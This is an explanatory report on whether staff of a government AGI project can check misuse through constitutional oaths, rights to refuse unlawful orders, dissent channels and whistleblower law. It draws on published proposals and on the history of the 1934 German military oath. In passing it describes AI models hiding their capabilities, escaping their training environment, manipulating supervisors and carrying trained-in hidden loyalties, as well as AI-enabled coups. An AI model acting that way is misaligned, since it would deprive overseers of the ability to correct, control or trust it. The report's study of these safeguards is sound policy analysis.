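# Oaths, refusal rights and whistleblower channels for staff of state AGI projects

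## What is a state AGI project, and why might its staff be a check on misuse?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. A state AGI project is an effort to build such AI under government ownership, direction or contractual control. Whoever runs the project could use this unusually powerful AI for private or unlawful ends. Staff might be a check on such misuse because they can refuse to help or report it. Legislators can strengthen this check by requiring staff to swear an oath to the constitution instead of to a leader, giving them a legal right to refuse unlawful tasks, and forbidding managers to punish those who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. An inspector general is an official inside a US agency who investigates waste, abuse and illegality and reports to both the agency's head and Congress.

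Definitions of AGI vary in how capable a system must be. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but then adds that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". An AI that equals a competent engineer or intelligence analyst in everything they do meets the first standard but falls well short of the second. The first is already enough to raise concerns about misuse, because a system that can do an analyst's job can also do it for an improper purpose.

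### The forms a project could take

A government could own the project. A ministry or new agency would hire the researchers, buy the computers and keep the models, either starting from scratch or nationalising a company that already has them. The government could instead form a partnership in which the state provides data, money, secure sites and supercomputers, companies provide models and engineers, and each side pays its own staff. Or the laboratories could stay private while the government directs them through contracts, with emergency powers in reserve to decide who gets scarce supplies first.

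In practice these forms mix. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of its ten key recommendations, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The proposal was largely a purchasing scheme. Congress would authorise and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also direct the secretary of defence to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks programmes of the highest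 national priority, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Suppliers have to fill DX orders ahead of their other business. These ratings get their legal force from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, so the plan would draw on emergency powers.

Michael Kuiken, a commissioner, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through "contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the Commission had more or less left the matter to the executive branch. It is still unclear who would employ the researchers and whom they would answer to.

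Employment status decides which legal protections a worker has. A contractor is a person or company that works for the government under contract and is not a government employee, even at a government-owned site. Contractors operate all but one of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories. A scientist at a contractor-run laboratory may hold a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, and draw a salary from a university or an engineering firm. An AGI project run through contracts would look much the same, since most of the people who know how to train the leading models work for private companies.

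### Where things stood in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, no government was publicly running an AGI project. A secret one might leave little trace, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that none exists. Public programmes do show how far the American and Chinese governments have come towards such a project.

The closest American program to a state AGI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's purpose is narrower. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform joining federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI agents, to train models for particular scientific fields, and to list at least twenty challenges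 in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. It does not mention AGI. Its clauses on outside partners cover intellectual property, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of users, but no clause covers staff who object to a task or want to report one. The order requires an annual progress report to the president, through his science adviser and budget director, but none to Congress.

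The mission has since grown as a partnership. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies contributing to its consortium. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. The aim is still scientific. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, summarizes it as doubling the productivity of research within a decade.

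On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" became the federal government's preferred name for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The phrase in the department's title is therefore not a sign of a change of course, and an American official who mentions a superintelligence programme may mean an ordinary AI system, such as a chatbot for a benefits office.

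Days later Trump set up the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal policy and consults companies, religious organisations and public interest groups, but is not charged with building models. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff. If a president placed an AGI project under a similar body, the chain of command between the president and the engineers would include very few people.

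Public ownership of AI companies was debated for much of 2026, mostly in terms of government shareholdings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, describes how the debate came into the open in June. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares. The shares would go to a public fund, which would have voting rights and seats on company boards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already been privately pitching a government stake. Trump then said that Washington might take stakes in the AI companies, as it had in other businesses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted roughly 20 private companies in which his administration held an interest. His former AI adviser David Sacks objected that nationalising AI would hasten a fusion of corporations and government that was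 already under way.

By July the figure under discussion had shrunk, and Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that by October Trump had ruled out nationalising the laboratories and would say only that he "might" take a stake in the two companies. Some commentators still want full nationalisation. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left in the hands of oligarchs.

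A government that owns 5% of OpenAI shares in its profits and has its views heard, but that stake alone doesn't let it decide what the researchers build or who may use it. Sanders's bill, which provides for votes and board seats, would come much closer to turning the companies' work into a state project.

The Chinese state is involved throughout the country's AI industry, but it has no visible single project to build AGI. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that officials concentrate on spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. Industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities have pushed Chinese developers to compete along several lines of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found, in a joint report on Chinese models, that China distributes open-weight models (ones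 that anybody can download and run) as a deliberate strategy, backed by state policy and capital. Whether this heavy state direction of an industry would count as a state AGI project depends on how much say officials have over the leading laboratories' research, and outsiders can see little of that.

### Why a leader needs other people

Misuse of an AGI project means using its systems or its authority to break the law or to escape legal and political control. An official might have the models search opponents' messages and movements for grounds to prosecute them. A minister might reserve the most capable model for private use and plan political strategy with it, while legislators and judges have only weaker ones. A director might order engineers to train a hidden loyalty to one person into the next model. Versions of all these appear in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), an analysis by the research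 organisation Forethought of how a small group could seize power with advanced AI. The paper predicts that some of the requests will sound respectable. For example, an official who wants exclusive access to a model can cite security or productivity.

The case for staff as a check starts from an old observation: rulers do very little with their own hands. Étienne de La Boétie, a French jurist, argued in the sixteenth century that a tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him. Forethought's authors restate the point for modern institutions. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a working population, and this dependence spreads power through society. (They go on to argue that AI could end it.)

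A leader who wants to use the project to surveil opponents needs everyone involved to do their work and keep quiet. Someone has to open the databases, someone has to adapt the model and remove whatever makes it decline such requests, and someone else has to assign the computing time. A manager has to approve the cost, and security officers will see unusual entries in the access logs. Each of these people can stall, ask for the order in writing, do the job badly or tell somebody.

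A scheme is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%, with ten people, and about 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and real colleagues do not decide independently, since one person's silence encourages others to stay silent and one resignation may set off several. Even so, a careful leader would limit the risk by keeping the group small, filling it with loyalists, and splitting the work so that most of those doing it cannot tell what it is for. Secrecy rules, which the project would need anyway to keep its models from foreign spies, help with all of that.

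A large staff is also a weaker check on misuse when its members can be readily replaced. In an illustrative scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign in protest and the press objects, but the president goes ahead because the systems can do the work of those who left.

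A more principled objection is that engineers, unlike a president, are not elected. Staff who sabotage a lawful policy because they dislike it are abusing their own position, and a project in which every employee held a veto would be accountable to nobody. A right of refusal can avoid this by covering only unlawful orders, but that leaves a gap. In a scenario from Forethought, a laboratory trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but management rejects them on the grounds that they would harm productivity. Nobody has given an unlawful order, so a right to refuse such orders would not have helped the engineers, although the finished system might later comply with requests that make a coup possible.

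### Allegiance, refusal and disclosure

Staff may resist misuse in different ways, and the law has to support each way differently. For example, a director might tell an engineer to connect a model to the private messages of opposition candidates.

If she thinks she serves the president, she will see this as an urgent assignment from the top, but if she thinks she serves the constitution, she has a reason to ask what legal authority the director has. Allegiance alone won't stop misuse, but it affects what she notices and what she feels entitled to do about it. She needs a loyalty she can tell apart from loyalty to the person giving the order, and it helps to have formed it before a crisis in which everyone around her says there is no time for such questions.

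Refusal means withholding work, as when a programmer declines to write the code. How much this achieves depends on how hard she is to replace. A lone programmer's refusal may delay the director by an afternoon, while a refusal by the only administrator who can unlock the database, or by a whole team, may stop the scheme. She also has to know what the task is for. If the director has only asked her to speed up a search tool, she has no reason to refuse. She needs some way to tell an unlawful order from an unwelcome one, and some confidence that saying no will not end her career. That confidence is hard to have in a secret project, where her managers can stop her from working by revoking her clearance, without dismissing her.

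Disclosure means informing someone with the power to act. One staff member can be enough, even if the director could easily replace her, but she depends much more on other people. She needs evidence, such as the written order or the access logs, or it will be her word against the director's. She also needs a recipient whom the law allows to hear classified information and whom the director does not control. An inspector general can interview staff and examine files, but cannot normally order the project to stop. Congressional committees, the groups of legislators who oversee particular agencies, can summon witnesses and put pressure on budgets if enough of their members want to. Disclosure fails if the right office receives her report and ignores it, even if she keeps her job.

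Refusal and reporting depend on each other. If a staff member refuses an order to help with surveillance but tells nobody, the director can give the task to a more compliant colleague. If she reports the order but keeps working, the surveillance continues while the inspector general investigates, which can take months. A director who has picked staff for personal loyalty may face neither refusal nor reports, because people who see nothing wrong with the order have no reason to refuse or report it.

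## What do the published proposals say about staff?

None of the main published plans for a state AGI project would have staff swear an oath to the constitution or give them a legal right to refuse an unlawful order. Most recommend protecting whistleblowers, usually in a sentence or two. One plan goes much further by giving staff a formal way to dispute decisions and the power to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model.

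The gaps exist partly because most authors were worried about accidents with powerful AI or about losing a race with China. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, offers employees the most. She assumes that Washington has already merged advanced AI development into one project under its direct control, and asks how to keep that project from causing a catastrophe. She places the danger of concentrated power outside the scope of her paper, though she does want a contingency plan for an "internal coup". That plan might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Her measures could also help staff who face a lawless director, though some fit that purpose better than others.

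### Disputing a decision from inside

A dissent channel is a formal internal route for staff to dispute a decision. Some channels only ensure that leaders hear the objection, and leaders owe the objector very little after that. Others have to resolve the dispute. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI project to have the second kind, which agencies tend to use where disagreements are technical. She expects the most serious disagreements in an AGI project to be about unsafe models.

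Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which employees can use to report possible safety failures at nuclear power plants. The State Department and the Department of Energy also have dissent channels. Some agencies open their channels only to their own employees, but she would open the AGI project's channel to contractors as well.

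Suppose an engineer believes that a new model is hiding what it can do, and her manager wants to carry on anyway. Under the proposal, she would file an objection, and could stay anonymous by having a surrogate argue her case. Three people would review it, who should understand the technical issue and ideally sit outside her chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests drawing them from the project's internal audit team. If she thinks the panel has not dealt with her concern, she can appeal, but Hastings-Woodhouse does not say to whom.

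The surrogate is there because staff have often avoided existing channels for fear of retaliation. Managers have occasionally retaliated even though most agencies forbid it. A surrogate would be less able to hide a complainant's identity in a secret project, where few people see any given piece of evidence. For example, if only four people had seen the test results described in the complaint, the director would have four suspects.

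The panel would also struggle with some kinds of misuse. Experts in machine learning can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities, but they are badly placed to judge whether a director has legal authority to search the private messages of opposition candidates. If they are the project's own auditors, they may also depend on that director for their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse separately suggests considering a special inspector general for the audit work, which would help. The government has created such offices for single programmes, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. Her reason is that ordinary inspectors general lack expertise in AI, but the office would also have legal powers to demand records and receive disclosures from whistleblowers, which an internal audit team does not have.

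For emergencies she proposes something faster, modelled on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. In the AGI version, contractors as well as officials could write an alert, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could deliver it to the president and the project's safety teams simultaneously. That would work well if a model were escaping its operators' control, but it would be useless to an engineer who wanted to report the president, because the president would receive the alert.

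Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, also want technical warnings to reach the top. They interviewed more than a hundred specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. A former senior intelligence executive suggested an ombudsman for AI control, which means keeping AI systems from acting against their operators' wishes. Harris and Harris think the job needs at least one full-time expert who has some authority over the whole project and reports directly to its leadership. They would also protect researchers whose assessments to the leadership contradict their own managers' claims. Both measures assume that the leaders are honest and that people below them are filtering what they hear, so neither would help an engineer whose concern is the leadership itself.

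### Stopping a training run

Hastings-Woodhouse's boldest proposal is that any technical employee, however junior, could halt a training run, for example because the model had tried to break out of its training environment or had become persuasive enough to manipulate its supervisors. The employee would have to go through only one person, a designated colleague. Senior staff would take turns in that role, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, so that it could not talk them out of acting.

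Longer halts would need approval from more senior people. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, the engineer has to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour. If they find the threat credible, the matter goes to the project's board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. The board makes the final decision. Before it allows training to resume, the technical team has to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing is safe.

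Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries where mistakes kill people or ruin products. Anyone on a Toyota production line may pull a cord to stop it. Airlines train junior crew to challenge their captains, a practice they adopted after several fatal accidents in the 1970s. The analogy is weaker where people disagree about what counts as a fault, as AI researchers often do. She sees this disagreement as a reason to give junior staff more power, because a project under pressure to move fast will tend to side with its least worried experts.

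She acknowledges that a spy, or an employee who opposes the whole project, could halt training while pretending to be worried about safety. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would limit the damage. But she does not cap the number of halts, and a run halted for an hour every day would lose about 4% of its computing time. As a fallback, she suggests letting staff request a pause, which the compliance or risk-monitoring team would have to review quickly. Whether that is enough depends on how fast things could go wrong. She cannot rule out a model improving itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes, so she considers an immediate power to halt more cautious.

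Speed matters less if the danger is a corrupt director. An engineer who discovers a plan to train a hidden loyalty into the next model may well have days to act, so a reviewed request could work as well as an instant halt, provided the reviewers do not answer to the director. The instant halt is also vulnerable because every request goes through one person, and a director who chooses that person can choose someone who will stall.

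The board's independence therefore matters a good deal. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress give it binding legal authority and fill it with technical experts. Her model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three of the five can come from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, though, while the AGI board could block the training of a large new model.

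The power to halt covers training models but not using them. An engineer told to search candidates' messages would probably be working with a finished model, so she would have no training run to stop. The board might still learn of the plan, because it would have to approve giving a model access to new systems or data. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to keep to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses of the AI to others, partly so that the board does not become too powerful. The board could therefore find that a model would search the messages accurately and without escaping, and approve the access.

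Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest to proposing a right of refusal in a footnote on the US Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Whirlpool v. Marshall*. The court held that workers may refuse a task without punishment if they reasonably fear death or serious injury. She suggests more research on how this might apply to AGI. She notes that such a right would let individuals decline their own duties but not stop the project, and that people would argue over what counts as a reasonable fear. It would not obviously help with an unlawful order either, since an engineer asked to spy on politicians is in no physical danger.

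### Reporting to someone else

Hastings-Woodhouse found it uncertain whether the law protects employees who use official dissent channels. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles reprisal complaints from federal employees, regards the question as "untested". She therefore backs a proposal by the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that Congress name dissent channels in the Whistleblower Protection Act, the main whistleblower law for federal staff. Contractors fall under a separate law, made permanent in 2016, which Congress would have to change in the same way.

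Her other amendment concerns what staff may report. The contractor law protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thinks a model has a 5% chance of escaping control may struggle to show that the danger is specific, especially when other experts put the chance near zero. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. This would matter most for reports of accidents, because existing whistleblower law generally treats illegality as a separate ground, so somebody reporting an unlawful order would not also have to prove a danger to the public.

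Harris and Harris want "explicit whistleblower protections and a duty to report". A duty could help an employee who is nervous about reporting, because she could tell her colleagues that she had no choice, and a manager who asked her to keep quiet would be asking her to break a rule. But Harris and Harris do not say who would receive the reports, what staff would have to report, or what would happen to someone who stayed silent. Without those details, a director might use the duty to discipline an unpopular engineer for failing to report something trivial.

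They are more definite about overseers, who should talk to the project's researchers "directly and constantly" and not rely on what its leaders choose to pass on. Dozens of people in government and in the AI companies had told them that corporate policy teams filter what officials learn. One former researcher said that laboratories were cracking down on staff suspected of talking to the government. These accounts are anonymous and concern private companies, where the overseers come from outside. In a state project, overseers from the executive branch may share a boss with the people they oversee. Regular conversations would still have one advantage over a hotline, because if every researcher meets an overseer each week, the director learns little from seeing that one of them had a meeting.

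Harris and Harris believe that the United States is in a race it has to win, and they admit that any such check would take time to build and slow the work down. They also admit that secrecy makes checks harder, because the project would have to limit information about its major decisions to a few people to prevent leaks. An employee outside that group may have excellent legal protection but know of nothing to report. Harris and Harris still want the checks in place from the beginning, and argue that credible democratic oversight would make other countries more willing to side with an American project than with a Chinese one.

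Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* treats whistleblowers as a failsafe. It gives priority to routine disclosure, in which the project tells many people what its models can do, who is using them and for what. They would include a large number of employees, executive branch officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors. Secure reporting channels and protection from reprisal are for cases where this openness fails. This order is sensible because routine disclosure does not depend on one person being brave. Disclosure also makes whistleblowing more likely to work, since employees who know what normal use looks like are more likely to recognise abuse.

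But the same paper's checklist for making a centralised project resistant to coups lists no rights for staff. It recommends oversight by several branches of government, formal rules on how officials may use the AI, and checks between senior people in the project. It includes whistleblower protection only indirectly, through a general instruction to apply the paper's other recommendations too.

Congress is the most important recipient of whistleblower reports in a dispute with the executive branch. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a list from 2026, calls for whistleblower reform in national security, "especially allowing whistleblowers to talk to Congress". Some national security staff can already do this, but only through narrow legal routes. The list does not specify which restrictions Congress should lift. It does identify a practical way to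 pass a reform. Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, and attaching a smaller measure to one of them is easier than passing a new law.

### Oaths and refusal

A search found no proposed oath for the staff of an AGI project. The closest is the Oxford Oath, a public draft for people who work on AI in general. It came out of an invitation-only workshop organised by OCTAI, a group at the University of Oxford, to write an ethical commitment for the profession. In OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, oath-takers promise before witnesses to honour human dignity, describe their work honestly and make their work "governable". They can swear in the presence of God or in the light of truth and their own conscience.

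The draft oath mentions no constitution, government or unlawful order. An engineer who had sworn it could reasonably conclude that searching candidates' messages was wrong, but could reach the same conclusion without the oath. An accompanying open letter addresses conflicts between conscience and the demands of the job. Its signatories undertake to "exercise wisdom in giving voice to conscience" and acknowledge that people differ widely in how free they are to speak out, but the letter does nothing to protect them.

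One possible reason for the lack of proposals is that American federal employees already swear to support and defend the Constitution when they start work, so authors may have assumed that staff of a government project would do the same. Engineers working for contractors, however, would not normally take that oath.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, explicitly relies on norms that government staff already follow. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that superintelligence would be safer with the state than with a start-up. He wrote that courts, laws and norms, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders, have restrained the American government for centuries, while AI companies' special governance arrangements failed the first time they were tested. His main addition is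 to suggest that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, so that Congress would know about the project, as it did not with the Manhattan Project.

The argument has some force, but generals have long training in which orders they may refuse, which a few hundred researchers moved from San Francisco to a secure site would lack. Aschenbrenner also expects the project to vet its researchers heavily, monitor them constantly and restrict their freedom to leave, because foreign spies would be trying to steal the models. Each of these measures would make staff a weaker check. An engineer with no legal right to refuse has few ways to protest besides resigning, and constant monitoring would expose a visit to an inspector general. Harris and Harris recount that OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, allegedly for leaking, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. He nevertheless proposed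 no protection for a project employee who wrote such a memo.

Forethought's policy list proposes that researchers at AI companies form a coalition, agree on uses of AI that they will not support, and enforce the agreement with boycotts. Each would sign an individual pledge, an approach meant to avoid trouble with competition law. The precedent is the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans helped found in 1945 and which supported the 1946 law putting atomic energy under civilian control. The coalition would be a substitute for a legal right to refuse such work, and it could act without waiting for Congress. It would be strongest before a project began, while companies were still competing for its members. Once those members worked behind a security perimeter, they might not be allowed to tell one another what they had been asked to do.

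### Plans without staff, and staff replaced by AI

The plan with the most official standing, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program", has no provision on dissent, refusal or reporting. The commission's remit helps to explain this. In the letter to Congress in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), the commission describes its task as reporting on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China.

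Staff are also missing from Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note with a draft treaty for a project run by the United States and allied democracies. Its checks operate between governments. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough for most decisions but not for major ones, which would need two-thirds. The leaders of all founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. Those leaders would need to know when to use the switches, but the draft has no clause that would let an engineer at an American site tell the Canadian or Japanese government that something was wrong.

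Several authors expect AI to do much of the project's work, which would leave fewer staff to protect. Aschenbrenner warns in a footnote that the head of a private laboratory could stage a coup without employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. He uses this to argue against private control, but a government project that automated its research would also lose the check that employees provide. Harris and Harris warn that automated research agents could leave a handful of people, or even one, running the most advanced work, whether in laboratories or in the national project.

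Forethought's coup paper recommends that employees keep their influence over AI development even after AI could replace them, and that different human teams control different stages of it. A director who wanted to corrupt a model would then have to get past several teams. The paper does not explain why a project would keep paying people it no longer needed. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the board limit what AI systems doing research may do and how much they may speed up the work. If they made research thirty times faster, she reasons, people might need to spend thirty times as many hours checking it.

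The table compares what the plans offer human staff. A dash means that no such provision turned up.

| Plan | Oath | Refusal | Internal dissent | Outside reporting | Contractors covered | Automation addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | — | Staff can halt training; refusal of dangerous work left to further research | Panel, surrogate and appeal | Broader whistleblower law; possible special inspector general | Yes | Limits on AI researchers' authority and speed |
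| Harris and Harris | — | — | Protected assessments to leadership; ombudsman | Duty to report; overseers speak directly to researchers | Implied, since the plan involves private laboratories | Warning that very few people may run the work |
| Forethought, *AI-Enabled Coups* | — | — | Employees keep influence, by unspecified means | Whistleblower protection as a failsafe | Implied, since most advice is for AI companies | Human teams control separate stages |
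| Forethought, *Policy ideas* | — | Voluntary pledges and boycotts | — | Easier access to Congress | Pledges only | Warning that nobody may be left to refuse |
| Forethought, international project | — | — | — | — | — | AI must not be loyal to one person or country |
| Situational Awareness | — | Existing norms | — | — | — | Warning about private laboratories |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | — | — | — | — | — | — |

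The empty cells could matter in practice. Forethought's policy list expects a government to design any AGI project in response to a crisis, when officials will use whatever template already exists. The list calls for somebody to write one that includes governing boards drawn from several institutions, outside audits, oversight that works under secrecy rules, and an expiry date. It does not mention staff there either. Anyone writing the template could borrow a dissent channel and a pause rule from Hastings-Woodhouse, but would have to draft an oath and a right of refusal from existing law for soldiers and civil servants.

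## What does an oath to the constitution change?

An oath to the constitution gives government staff almost no legal protection. Its main use is to establish, before any crisis, that they owe their loyalty to the constitution rather than to whoever is giving the orders. It also gives someone who refuses an order a reason that colleagues and judges will recognise. It is harder to tell whether swearing an oath makes people behave better, because the best experiments concern cheating for a few pence, which is very different from defying a boss.

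### What Americans in government swear

Article VI of the US Constitution requires legislators, judges and executive officials to swear or affirm that they will support it. The Constitution does not specify the wording of these oaths, as Federal News Network's *I do solemnly swear* (2021) explains. Congress set the wording in a statute, the U.S. Code's *Oath of office* (2024), for everyone elected or appointed to an office in the civil service or uniformed services except the president, whose oath is in the Constitution.

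A new federal employee promises to "support and defend the Constitution" against enemies at home and abroad, to "bear true faith and allegiance" to it, and to "well and faithfully discharge the ..." of her office. She also declares that she has no "mental reservation or purpose of evasion". She does not promise to obey the president or the head of her agency. An engineer hired by a federal AGI agency would take this oath, as military officers do, but a contractor's engineer would not.

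Enlisted soldiers, who rank below officers, take a different oath. They make the same promises of support and allegiance to the Constitution, but also promise to "obey the orders of the President of the United States" and of the officers above them. The final phrase limits this obedience to what regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law, allow. According to the U.S. Army's *Oath of Enlistment*, the current text took effect in 1962 and replaced wording first adopted in 1789.

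The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders* treats the difference between the officer and enlisted oaths as important. It says the officer oath includes no promise of obedience because officers are supposed to judge whether an order is lawful before they pass it down. Enlisted soldiers may not carry out unlawful orders either, but the main responsibility lies with the officers above them.

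This probably gives the oath's wording too much credit. Even the most junior civil service clerk swears the same oath as officers, and nobody expects the clerk to act as a constitutional safeguard. Officers differ in their rank, training and legal advisers, none of which AGI staff would gain by taking the oath.

### The oath to Hitler

Germany changed its military oath twice in under two years. Under the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War, soldiers swore loyalty to the constitution and its institutions. After Adolf Hitler became chancellor in 1933, they swore to serve their people and fatherland. On 2 August 1934, the day President Paul von Hindenburg died, every soldier swore a new oath before God. They promised "unconditional obedience" to Hitler by name and said they were ready to die for this oath.

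The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Military Oaths* attributes this oath to the military's own leaders rather than to Hitler. They wanted to win his favour and keep some control over the army's place in the Nazi state. The defence minister, General Werner von Blomberg, also hoped to bind Hitler more closely to the army and draw him away from the Nazi Party. But Krausnick (1955), in *Vorgeschichte und Beginn des militärischen Widerstandes gegen Hitler*, found that the ceremony failed to create full mutual trust and that friction between army and party leaders returned within months.

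The oath mattered more once some officers began to consider removing Hitler. Field marshals Gerd von Rundstedt and Erich von Manstein both turned the conspirators away and reminded them of the oath they had all sworn, according to World History Encyclopedia's *The 1944 Plot to Assassinate Hitler*. According to the bookseller Blackwell's synopsis of Robert Kane's history of the officer corps, the oath had a strong psychological effect on proud men with a tradition of obedience, who kept following Hitler in a war they knew they were losing. The American journalist William Shirer, quoted in Facing History & Ourselves' *Pledging Allegiance*, was less charitable, writing that the oath let more officers excuse themselves from personal responsibility for the crimes they carried out.

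It is now hard to tell sincere scruples about the oath from excuses. The Holocaust Memorial Museum says would-be resisters spoke of a dilemma of honour "honestly for some, conveniently for others". After the war, officers had an obvious motive to blame the oath, and several tried unsuccessfully to use it as a defence at the Nuremberg trials. But Rundstedt and Manstein had cited it to fellow officers during the war, so it can't have been purely a post-war invention. Fear also kept people in line, since military courts had more than 15,000 deserters executed. The oath did not stop Claus von Stauffenberg, who had also sworn it, from planting a bomb beside Hitler on 20 July 1944.

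The German case is better evidence that personal oaths do harm than that constitutional oaths do good. Officers who had served in the 1920s had sworn loyalty to the Weimar constitution, but they still swore obedience to Hitler when their commanders told them to. An AGI project would therefore need an oath whose wording only the legislature can change. Otherwise, a director could replace it with a personal pledge and use that pledge to identify objectors. The oath to Hitler exposed objectors among civilians as well. The theologian Karl Barth lost his professorship over it, and Martin Gauger, a young prosecutor, lost his post.

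Civil servants in Nazi Germany swore to be loyal and obedient to Hitler and, in the same sentence, to observe the law. The promise to observe the law gave them little basis for resisting, because Hitler's government could make laws without parliament. A constitution protects staff where ordinary law may not, but only while courts and legislators treat it as binding.

German soldiers today swear to serve the Federal Republic loyally and to bravely defend "das Recht und die Freiheit" (the right and freedom, though "Recht" can also mean law) of the German people. The pledge names neither a leader nor the constitution. *Ein problematischer Eid* (2005), by the German civil liberties group Humanistische Union, argued that soldiers should at last swear to the constitution itself, and recalled how hard some of the 1944 conspirators had found it to break their oath.

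| Oath | Allegiance | Promise of obedience |
|---|---|---|
| US civil servants and military officers | The Constitution | None |
| US enlisted soldiers | The Constitution | To the president and superior officers, within military law |
| German soldiers from August 1934 | Hitler personally | To Hitler, without conditions |
| German soldiers today | The Federal Republic | None |

### Can anyone enforce it?

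Breaking the American oath of office is not an offence in itself. The statute, reproduced in full in the Indian Health Service's *Personnel Delegation #19*, contains no penalty. If an engineer helps a director search opposition candidates' messages, both may be prosecuted for the search, but not for breaking their oaths.

In *Cole v. Richardson* (1972), a case about an oath for Massachusetts state employees, the Supreme Court treated such oaths as a general commitment to live by constitutional processes, not as a way to create specific responsibilities. Under that reading, employees can't be prosecuted over vague words, but the oath is also a weak basis for a legal duty to refuse anything in particular.

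The closest thing to a penalty for breaking the oath is in the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars from public office people who swore to support the Constitution as legislators or officers and then took part in insurrection or rebellion. This might apply to a project director who joined a coup, but it is unlikely to apply to an engineer, who would be an ordinary employee rather than an officer. It would not apply to unlawful surveillance that fell short of a revolt.

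German law separates the promise from the duty more clearly. Section 7 of the Soldiers Act, reproduced in LexMea's *Soldatengesetz*, makes loyal service and brave defence legal obligations in almost the same words as the pledge, so a soldier owes both whether or not he feels bound by what he swore. But career soldiers must still swear the oath to keep their jobs. Section 46, set out in Haufe's *Soldatengesetz § 46 Entlassung*, requires the military to dismiss any who refuse. Conscripts could decline their version of the pledge and lose only their chance of promotion.

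Neither country's oath protects the person who keeps it. If the director fires the engineer for refusing to search the messages, she can say she kept her oath, but the American statute does not forbid him to fire her. Her protection has to come from the law on refusing orders and reporting wrongdoing.

### Does the oath license disobedience?

An oath can still settle which loyalty comes first. If a project's director tells an engineer "you work for the president", she can answer that she swore allegiance to the constitution. But some people think that answer is mistaken and arrogant.

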